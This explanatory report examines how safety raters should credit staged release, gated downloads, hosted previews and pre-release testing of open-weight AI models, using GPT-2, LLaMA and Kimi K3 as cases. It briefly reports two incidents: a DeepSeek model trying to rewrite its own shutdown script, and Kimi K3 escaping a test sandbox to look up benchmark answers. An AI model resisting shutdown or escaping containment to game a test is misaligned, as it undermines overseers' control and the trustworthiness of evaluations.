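# Crediting staged release and pre-release external access for open-weight AI models

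## What are staged release and pre-release access?

Staged release means widening access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model in steps, with time between the steps to look for problems. Pre-release access means letting outside testers examine a model before the public can get it. Both matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, because a developer cannot take such a model back after publishing it. Organisations that publish safety ratings of AI developers have to decide whether a developer who held the files back for a few weeks, or who let a testing company look first, deserves a better mark than one who uploaded everything on the first day.

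### What weights are, and why publishing them is final

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for tiered release of open-weight models, explains that weights set how the model prioritises different parts of its input. Together, they hold what the model has learned. They are stored as files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. Most developers who publish weights do not publish their training code and data, which is why Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open source".

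A website that hosts the files can delete them, which deters casual users, but copies remain on other people's machines, and Bengio and colleagues point out that a motivated person can still get one. A developer also cannot force a correction on people who run their own copy. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call weight release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any later time but can never close it again.

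With a hosted model, every request goes through servers that the developer controls. The developer can log requests, run classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), ban abusers, repair a weakness or switch the model off. It can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that developers permanently lose these options once the weights are out.

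The only remaining safeguards are those trained into the weights, chiefly a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and they are weak. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) reports that a few dozen examples and some minutes of further training defeated even training methods meant to resist tampering. When UK AISI later tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers tried again. Most people lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards, but as Tse and colleagues observe, one professional team can do it and post the result for everyone else.

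DeepSeek wrote this difference into its rules in December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported that the company will assess weight release separately from its website and API, and will test every open-weight candidate without the safeguards on its servers. Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without those safeguards and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

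### Five steps a rater may meet

Developers use these terms loosely, so it helps to distinguish five steps. They differ in what each party holds and how much the developer can still undo.

The oldest approach is to publish smaller versions first. A developer trains the same design at several sizes, releases the weakest, and holds back the stronger ones while watching how people use it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. The company explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that larger versions tended to write more coherently, that it worried about their misuse, and that findings from the smaller versions could inform how it handled the larger ones. A small version can't be recalled once it is released, so this approach can only prevent misuse of the sizes the developer hasn't yet released. It also works only to the extent that a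 small model's problems resemble a large one's.

In a gated download, only approved applicants get the weights. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, has a demonstration page called *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*. Visitors log in, review the conditions and apply, and someone checks each request by hand. Gating lets the developer choose who receives the weights but gives it little control over what they do next. Each recipient has a full copy, and the developer has no more technical control over that copy than over a public one, so the developer must rely on a contract and the recipient's reputation.

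In a hosted preview, people can use the model on the developer's servers for a period but cannot download the weights, so the developer can still monitor use, ban users and withdraw the model. Some providers also let customers train a model further on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's machines. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a policy post from Thinking Machines, the developer of the open-weight Inkling models, places this option between ordinary hosted use and open weights, because it allows more misuse than ordinary hosted use but the provider can still monitor use and revoke access. The developer loses these controls if the weights leak. Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

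A defender-first window gives selected defenders, such as security teams or the maintainers of widely used software, access to the model before the public so that they can prepare protections. Z.ai tried one in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find software vulnerabilities. The company delayed releasing the weights publicly for two weeks, gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, and conceded that it would have no control over use after that, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported. Concordia AI later wrote its guide with Z.ai, so the guide's praise of GLM-5.3 as an example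 is not independent. Early access alone is also not protection, and in Commey's mathematical model of release decisions, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a window counts as a head start only if defenders finish deploying their protections before attackers obtain a comparable model and before the public release.

Pre-release access for outside evaluators has another purpose, to gather evidence. An outside evaluator is any tester the developer does not employ, whether a company, a non-profit, an academic group or a government institute. Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access to Inkling and divided the work among them. Scale AI tested for violations of the developer's rules, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to get Inkling to help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

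Pre-release access may be limited to sending requests to a hosted model. If it includes the weights, testers can also carry out adversarial fine-tuning, training away the model's refusals to find out what it can do without them. UK AISI's researchers considered full-access audits one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is the federal body that tests advanced models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a broad survey of large AI models, proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose the testers, partly so that auditors need not fear losing their early access after an unflattering finding.

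One rollout can include several of these steps. Tse and colleagues report that vetted partners evaluated GLM-5.3 first, wider hosted access followed, and the full weights came last. A rater who scores each step under a separate heading could count the same two weeks three times.

### How "staged release" changed its meaning

In 2019, "staged release" referred to releasing a series of models, as when OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, each larger than the one before. The term now usually refers to releasing a single model to one audience after another. Bengio and colleagues define it as release to progressively larger groups. Thinking Machines sketches a path from hosted access for a limited population, through monitored general availability, to open weights, and adds that the path need not end in publication. The term has also spread to models whose weights never leave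 the developer. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer.

The two kinds of staged release teach the developer different things. A developer that starts with a smaller version learns about a weaker model in wide use, while one that starts with a small audience learns about the full model in limited use. A company can cut back access to a hosted model after opening it widely, but it cannot withdraw published weights, so the earlier stages must achieve their purpose before the weights are published. A developer's claim to have done a staged release therefore tells a rater little unless the developer also explains whether the model or the audience grew between stages, and what it was looking for in the meantime. There is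 no standard interval between stages, but serious research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks, months and sometimes years, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which puts Z.ai's two weeks at the short end.

### The four dates to record

A single "release date" omits most of what a rater needs. Commey proposes recording four dates for each model: when the developer announced it, when people could use it on a hosted service, when the weights became available, and when a given group could put it to effective use.

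The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and opened hosted access to it on July 16, 2026, then published the weights on July 27, after an eleven-day hosted preview. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss had their weights released on the day they were announced, while the weights of the largest GPT-2 model came out 264 days after its announcement. The release date is the day the weights actually became available, even if the developer had planned otherwise, as with Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only after the two weeks of evaluation, as planned.

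The date of effective use needs to refer to a named group, because not everyone who can download a model can run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, for Kimi K3. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the chips needed to run the largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own premises at $200,000 or more, excluding servers, though renting is often easier. The smaller gpt-oss model fits in 16 gigabytes of memory. A national laboratory might run all three models within days, while a lone criminal or a small hospital might be able to run only the smaller gpt-oss model until someone produces compact versions of the other two.

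An evaluation that began after the weights were published may be good research, but it cannot have informed the decision to publish them.

### Ratings, credit and the two cases

A developer safety rating is an outside organisation's published comparison of how AI companies handle risk. The organisation usually scores each company against a list of practices and combines the scores into a grade. Credit means the points, or the better grade, that a developer earns for a practice. A rater can credit a careful test and still think the developer should not have released the weights. Open-weight developers fit badly into lists that reward monitoring users or withdrawing a faulty model, because they lose the ability to do these things when they publish the weights. Much of what a rater can still score therefore happens before release.

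The case for crediting these steps is that an open-weight release cannot be undone. The weeks before publication are the last in which anyone can find a problem and still act on it fully, by retraining the model, warning the people who would have to defend against it, or keeping the weights private. After publication, they can do little more than issue a warning. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives this as the reason why every action before an open-weight release matters more. Some developers have committed, at least on paper, to act on what they find. Under DeepSeek's policy, a model that reaches the level of the leading closed models in any of four risk areas stays unpublished unless the company can document a sufficient safety margin. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, expects the company to hold back and adjust models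 that fall short. Such steps take time, and a developer may lose users because rivals often publish on the day they announce. If ratings ignore these steps, developers who take them risk losing users without earning a better score.

The argument against crediting these steps is that they may not make a release any safer. A developer may delay for commercial reasons. Commey notes that controlled access protects subscription revenue and usage data whether or not it improves security, and outsiders can't easily distinguish a preview meant to sell subscriptions from one that a safety team requested. Testing may also have no effect on the decision to release. Thinking Machines published Inkling after its outside testers found no meaningful added risk. A sound process would also have released a harmless model, but the company had not yet published its stop conditions, the findings that would make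 it delay, change or cancel a release, so outsiders could not tell whether worse results would have changed its decision. People may also already be able to download an adequate substitute, meaning another model with the same relevant capability. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b for practical biological knowledge before releasing it in August 2025, open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. In such cases the marginal risk, which is what a release adds to the dangers from existing models and tools, is small, so a delay can prevent little harm. A delay may even cause harm. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, commercial hosted models refused to analyse the attack code, and the team finished the work with a copy of GLM-5.2 that it ran itself. A rating that rewarded delay for its own sake would have given Z.ai credit if it had still been withholding those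 weights.

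## What did the staged release of GPT-2 show?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. It had trained the model on 40 gigabytes of web text to predict the next word. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening passage for a page or more, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI kept this version private because it worried that people would use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI published a version about 8% of the size instead.

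At this point OpenAI was only withholding a model and had announced no further stages. It called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. The name "staged release" came in May, when OpenAI published a second, larger version and, in the words of MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), "revised its stance".

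| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and its reasons for withholding the rest |
| May | 355 million | 23% | The factors behind its decision, and sample text from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the first six months, the names of four research partners, and a model-sharing agreement |
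| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector for GPT-2 text and findings from partners |

(OpenAI's early posts give the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million. They are the same models.)

### How OpenAI used the nine months

OpenAI hoped to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. In May, OpenAI began sharing the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security, and by August it had named four institutions. Cornell University studied how easily readers are fooled by generated text. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was examining whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after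 someone had trained the model further on specialised material.

The partners signed a legal agreement, which OpenAI published so that other developers could copy it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's technical report on the release, lists the terms. Partners had to report every four weeks, submit their findings for a safety review 30 days before publishing them, and get OpenAI's approval. Some control of this kind makes sense when a leak would be permanent. But the agreement also gave OpenAI a say over what its testers could publish, so a rater should treat the partners as outside evaluators with limited independence.

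At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles, some by GPT-2 and some from the New York Times. In one group, 72% of readers found the GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for the real ones. Someone had generated many samples and periodically picked some to show, as a disinformation operation would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. The selection matters because OpenAI had estimated in February that GPT-2 wrote a reasonable sample only about half the time, even on familiar topics such as Brexit.

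In the post announcing the release of the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

Cornell also compared the model sizes. Readers gave the 355-million version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small gain in the last step made it more inclined to publish the full model. This is the clearest public link between research done in an interval and a decision at the end of it. But about three quarters of the rise in credibility from the 355-million version to the full model had already come with the 774-million version, which anyone could download from August, so if credibility was the danger, the August release needed the most care.

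The Middlebury team, a partner chosen to look for misuse, trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each. Automatic detectors did poorly on this text, although the team thought the detectors could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. OpenAI went ahead with the release despite these findings. That may well have been right, since showing that a group could make propaganda with GPT-2 does not show that it would gain much by doing so. OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plan. It had not said which findings would, so nobody outside could tell how close Middlebury's came to changing it.

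OpenAI built a detector itself by training RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell the full GPT-2's output from the human-written web pages that GPT-2 had learned from. The detector recognised about 95% of the generated text. OpenAI judged this too low for the detector to work alone, and wanted people to combine it with human judgment, public education and metadata about where a text came from. In August it had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

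Detection accuracy of 95% is far too low when few articles are machine-written. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag about 100 machine-written articles and 10 human-written ones.

One result from the detection work favours earlier release. Text from larger models was harder to recognise, but training detectors on that text made them more accurate and more robust. Defenders therefore benefit from access to the largest model, or at least to its output. OpenAI had partly met this need in May by publishing about 250,000 samples for each model size and sampling setting, including samples from the versions it was still withholding, so researchers could study the full model's output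 without being able to run it.

All of this research could also have happened after an immediate release, and some of it would have gone faster with more people involved. But because of the intervals between releases, OpenAI had Cornell's scores, Middlebury's models and its own detector while it could still decide to withhold the full weights.

### Other groups rebuilt the model

OpenAI conceded from the start that others could reproduce GPT-2. It expected the delay to limit who would do so at first and to give researchers time for discussion. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that renting the chips for a month would cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error, and that another organisation would probably need at least a couple of months to reproduce the model. The cost estimate was close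 to a later calculation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison, that training the original had cost OpenAI about $43,000.

Howard concluded that the $100,000 price would not stop the most serious threat, a foreign government that wanted to swing an election, but would stop small organisations, including many that might help to build defences. Howard still valued the extra time, comparing it to the computer security practice of warning people about a flaw before publishing the details, and ended up undecided about whether OpenAI should release the model.

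In the first well-known attempt to copy GPT-2, Leahy (2019) announced a replication of the 1.5-billion-parameter version on June 6 and then, on June 13, a decision not to release it. Leahy had used hardware more powerful than OpenAI's for about a week, but the copy was poor. On a standard test of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and Leahy's model 43.79. On another, the scores were 8.63 and 109.47. Leahy wrote in an *Addendum* that the model was probably less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2, and credited OpenAI with helping to establish this. The flaws looked easy to fix, but Leahy did not fix them. A rater who had accepted the first announcement would have wrongly concluded in early June that the full GPT-2 had an adequate substitute.

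By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it knew of no public release of a full-size model. Hugging Face had decided against releasing a large version. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the larger sizes of Grover, a similar model, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. For about six months, the delay lasted because the people who could have ended it chose not to. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's decision influenced other developers, though some of them might have been cautious anyway.

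In August, after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 but before it released the 1.5-billion-parameter version, Gokaslan and Cohen, two recent master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. The students had no earlier experience with language models. They adapted Grover's code, collected web pages from links on Reddit, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard tests. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that delaying a release protects people only if the model is hard to replicate, and that GPT-2 was not.

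The Brown team had also tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions, but got no answer and published. Leahy, who had talked with OpenAI, held back. OpenAI acknowledged in August that such conversations were difficult, because they touch on private systems and it's often unclear whom to approach in another organisation. A developer that relies on others to hold back needs to be easy to reach, although two cases prove little and the Brown team had its own reasons for publishing.

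### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many academics who worked on language disliked the announcement. Howard summarised their complaint as being that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. In tweets collected by the technology site Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing the work. Mark Riedl thought the work was good, but saw that withholding it inflated its reputation and let OpenAI talk about saving the world.

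The online magazine The Gradient published one essay for and one against releasing the full GPT-2 model. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued that suppressing access is right for only some kinds of dangerous technology, and that GPT-2 was not one of them. The reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, rejected the comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakes possible. It argued that fakes had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

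Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered the charge by telling MIT Technology Review that people building very powerful AI would need many historical examples of how to handle risky research, and that developers would have to create them where none existed. Some of the sceptics partly agreed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little in GPT-2's case because the work was easy to replicate, but expected it to set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual process but questioned the fanfare. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI called it a useful experiment, though OpenAI was a member of that organisation.

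Outsiders can't determine OpenAI's motives, and the company may have wanted both attention and safety. The public record weakens the claim that the staged release was purely a publicity stunt, because a stunt would not have needed four research partnerships or a detector that its makers described as inadequate. But most of that record did not exist in February, when critics had little more than a dramatic announcement to judge, so their suspicion was reasonable.

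### Whether the delay prevented harm

OpenAI watched for misuse throughout the staged release. By November 2019 it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. In a 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI said this gave it the confidence to publish the full weights.

The finding is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could not monitor downloaded copies and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Even if there was no misuse, there are several possible reasons. The smaller versions may have been too weak to be worth the trouble, spammers may have had cheaper methods that worked well enough, or the delay may have kept a useful tool from people who would have abused it. Nine months without misuse would fit any of these explanations, and there is no way to observe what would have happened if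 OpenAI had released the full model on the first day. Cornell's scores count somewhat against the third explanation, since the version that people could download in August was almost as convincing as the full version, which was still withheld.

The final stage is the hardest to defend as a protective measure. OpenAI's timeline lists an 8.3-billion-parameter model that Nvidia had trained by August, and by November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. The Brown team's weights had been public for at least 68 days. OpenAI was therefore no longer keeping the capability from anyone. It said it had continued with the plan so that other developers would have a test case of a complete staged release.

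That is a benefit, but a different one. The last stage gave the partners time to finish their work and showed that a developer could keep to a schedule. It also had a drawback, if Vanya Cohen of the Brown team was right that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI moved some way towards this view in November, when it said it was publishing the full weights to help people detect GPT-2's output.

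Staged release was still a recommended tactic in 2023, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, whose author was also the first author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2. OpenAI, however, offered its next model, GPT-3, only as a hosted service in 2020, partly to earn money and partly so that it could change people's access if the model turned out to be harmful. In a 2024 essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), Clark compared the GPT-2 decision to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

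### What a rater could have credited in 2019

The staged release of GPT-2 showed very little in February. OpenAI had given its reasons and admitted its doubts, which deserves some credit for openness, but it had named no outside testers, described no research programme and set no further stages. A rater who gave credit for a staged release then would have been rewarding a plan that OpenAI had not yet announced.

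The May release gave raters more evidence to assess. OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed in releasing the second version, a 355-million-parameter model, including how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others might replicate the model, and how much demand there was for good uses. It also said that many groups could already train a similar model, which is an argument about marginal risk. Anyone could download and check the sample texts.

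By August a rater could have confirmed most of the important claims without relying on OpenAI. The partners were named institutions that would have answered a rater's questions, Kreps and McCain had published their research in *Foreign Affairs*, and the text of the sharing agreement was public. OpenAI had also kept its promise to return to the subject after six months. The partners' main findings came out in November with the full weights, so they could have informed the release decision, but outsiders saw them too late to object to it.

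Even then, the release would have lacked a stop condition that an outsider could apply and testing that was independent of OpenAI. OpenAI called it "plausible" that a bad finding would change its plan, but gave no threshold. It also controlled who tested the model, and testers needed its approval to publish. A careful rater could have given credit for the research, the partnerships and the published data, marked the stop condition as absent, and given no credit for the 264-day delay itself. A comparable model was already available to download for the last ten weeks of the delay.

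## Do gated downloads and hosted previews count as stages?

Few developers have copied GPT-2's release in successively larger sizes. Most who open a model gradually now either give the full weights to approved applicants or let people use the model on a server before anyone can download it. Either step counts as a stage if, and only if, someone uses the interval to look for problems and a bad enough finding would change the release.

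### Meta's gated downloads

Meta tried gated downloads twice. In May 2022 it announced OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, about as large as GPT-3. Anyone could download the smaller models in the family, but researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories had to apply for OPT-175B, and its licence ruled out commercial use. Meta wanted to let outsiders study a model of a size few of them could otherwise examine.

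On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and again decided on applications for access case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta kept approving applicants and asked websites to take copies down, but by then people could get LLaMA without asking Meta. Within days, an independent programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop.

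One leak is enough to defeat gating, because a leaked copy works as well as the original and anyone can copy it again. The number of recipients therefore matters as much as how trustworthy they are. Suppose each approved researcher has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the files, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 2% with 20 recipients and about 63% with 1,000. Careful vetting lowers the risk from each recipient, but approving more people can cancel out that reduction.

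A leak also takes away the developer's control over the release schedule. Commey's model of defender-first windows assumes that the developer sets the date of public release, and it leaves out leaks by the chosen recipients. Meta had announced no public release of LLaMA, but the weights were public after about a week.

Developers also use the word "gated" for very different checks. Hugging Face lets a developer approve requests by hand or have the site approve them automatically, so that anyone who fills in a form and accepts the licence gets the files at once. Automatic approval records names and binds people to terms, but it keeps nobody out. Vetting requires someone to confirm applicants' identities, ask what they want the model for, and turn some away. A rater can ask the developer for its written criteria, the number of people it approved and refused, and the usual time to a decision.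 If thousands applied and the developer refused none, the process was closer to registration than to vetting.

OPT-175B and LLaMA would have been weak examples of staged release even with perfect vetting. Giving researchers the chance to look for problems had some value, but Meta did not describe a next step or say what findings would lead it to widen or end access. Once LLaMA leaked, Meta could not have acted on such findings.

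### Kimi K3's eleven days

A hosted preview avoids the leak problem as long as the developer keeps the weights secure. The best-documented recent case is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that was available through the company's apps and API from July 16, 2026. Moonshot promised in its launch post, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, to release the full weights by July 27.

Around the time of the launch, UK AISI wrote that it intended to test K3 once the weights were public. Instead, it and CAISI tested the hosted model and published their results on July 23, a week into the preview and four days before the weights came out. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, covers two tests of hacking ability.

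The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. A model receives a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tries to turn it into a working attack. On each of the 41 tasks, the model earns credit for progress, from reaching the vulnerable code to gaining full control of the target, which means it can run any code there. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking as of June, scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never gained full control, while the leading US models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

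In the second test, K3 had to attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 took less than half the effort of the full attack. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes listed four other publicly released models that had done so, all of them closed. The best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

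K3 was "well behind" its US rivals, as Shen's headline said, but it was a clear step up from GLM-5.2. The comparison with GLM-5.2 matters more for a decision about publishing weights, because people could already download GLM-5.2 but not the American models.

For someone without special access, the practical gap between K3 and the American models was also smaller than the gap in their scores. The institutes tested the American models with safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do, but the public gets them with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack, so an ordinary user could get roughly the ability that the institutes measured.

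### What the institutes could not establish

UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary. They ran only some of their cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and didn't explain what the difficulty was. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone, which made it less certain than their estimates for other models. The simulated network contained an attack route its designers had built in, and the testers gave K3 its first foothold inside. The network had no defenders and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms, so the test can't show how K3 would do against a company that was watching for attacks. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it a foothold.

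They also tested only for hacking. In August, K3 drew scrutiny because it had escaped a test sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). By then, Moonshot could no longer withdraw the model.

The published evidence doesn't support crediting Moonshot with letting two governments test its model before release. The institutes did not disclose how they got access, and from July 16 any customer could send requests to K3. They did not mention help from Moonshot, a helpful-only model or early access to the weights, and the remark about the hosting setup suggests that they had less access than they wanted. Moonshot may have helped privately, but without evidence of that, a rater should record that the institutes tested K3 during a public preview, not that Moonshot gave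 them pre-release access.

### Whether the preview was a safety step

The preview did make a public warning possible. When a company announces a model and releases its weights on the same day, no outsider can test the announced model and publish a warning while the company can still withhold the weights. With K3, anyone who read the assessment knew four days ahead that a stronger hacking model was about to become downloadable. If K3 had matched the leading American models, Moonshot would have learned that outsiders knew this while it could still withhold the weights.

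But Moonshot had fixed the date on the first day, and it gave a technical reason. It said it was working with inference partners, the companies that run models for customers, and with the maintainers of open-source software to ensure a reliable rollout. That explanation is plausible, though it has nothing to do with safety. K3 has a new design that other people's software had to support, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* page counted down to July 27, and it still gave that date with less than two days left, after the institutes had published their findings.

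Moonshot also had commercial reasons to release the weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the magazine that publishing the weights would let Moonshot use capacity other companies had built. K3's licence requires some businesses that sell hosted access to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, so the eleven days may also have given the company time to negotiate. Moonshot did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment.

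These facts make a commercial explanation likely, but they don't settle whether the preview was useful. A company can open a preview to win customers and still stop a release when testers find something alarming. A more serious problem is that Moonshot named no finding that would have stopped this one. Lv (2026) confirmed in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the company published the weights on the promised day, and there is no public sign that the assessment played a part in the decision. An outsider can't tell whether Moonshot read the assessment and reasonably decided that K3 was safe enough, or whether nobody there considered changing the date.

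### The second preview

Three months later, Moonshot released an upgraded model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on almost the same schedule, and this time it reported on safety. Hosted access opened on October 23, 2026, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by November 4. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, was live by that date.

During training, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score. Moonshot removed both for the open-weight release and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then compared the version it meant to publish with an uncut version on writing working attacks for recently disclosed flaws in programs such as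 the Linux kernel. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts and the released version solved 81%.

Maier called the comparison rare and worth having, but judged the reduction modest. Constantin reported that K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks on the same test. The upgrade would therefore have added about 57 percentage points, and the cuts removed fewer than 10 of them, about a sixth.

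Moonshot also said that it did not want open weights to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is much closer to a stop condition than anything it published about K3, since it implies that Moonshot would not release a model that was ahead of everyone else's at hacking. But Moonshot judged K3.1 Pro by its own internal benchmark, and outsiders can't check the effect of the cuts even with the public weights, because they don't have the uncut version.

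On Moonshot's internal test, K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. While K3.1 Pro was available only as a hosted service, the testing company Artificial Analysis published scores that reversed this order, with K3.1 Pro at 64% on its Cyber Index and a version of V4.1-Flash at 57% (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Both results may be right, because the tests measure different skills. But they support different conclusions about whether K3.1 Pro would raise the level of hacking ability that people could download, and this disagreement was public about ten days before the weights were due.

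UK AISI published its assessment, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), on December 8, more than a month after the weights were released and too late for this window. The institute found that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. The finding roughly fits Moonshot's description of the model as some months behind the best closed ones, although UK AISI found it comparable to Mythos 5 rather than behind it.

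The two previews were almost the same length. In July, the institutes used the time to publish a warning about a model well short of the frontier. In the autumn, a much stronger model became available for download before UK AISI had published its assessment. However, Moonshot itself had done far more the second time. A rater could fairly credit it for cutting the training data and publishing the comparison, but Moonshot finished that work before October 23, and the twelve days of hosted access added nothing to it.

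### Publishing weights after a model is out of date

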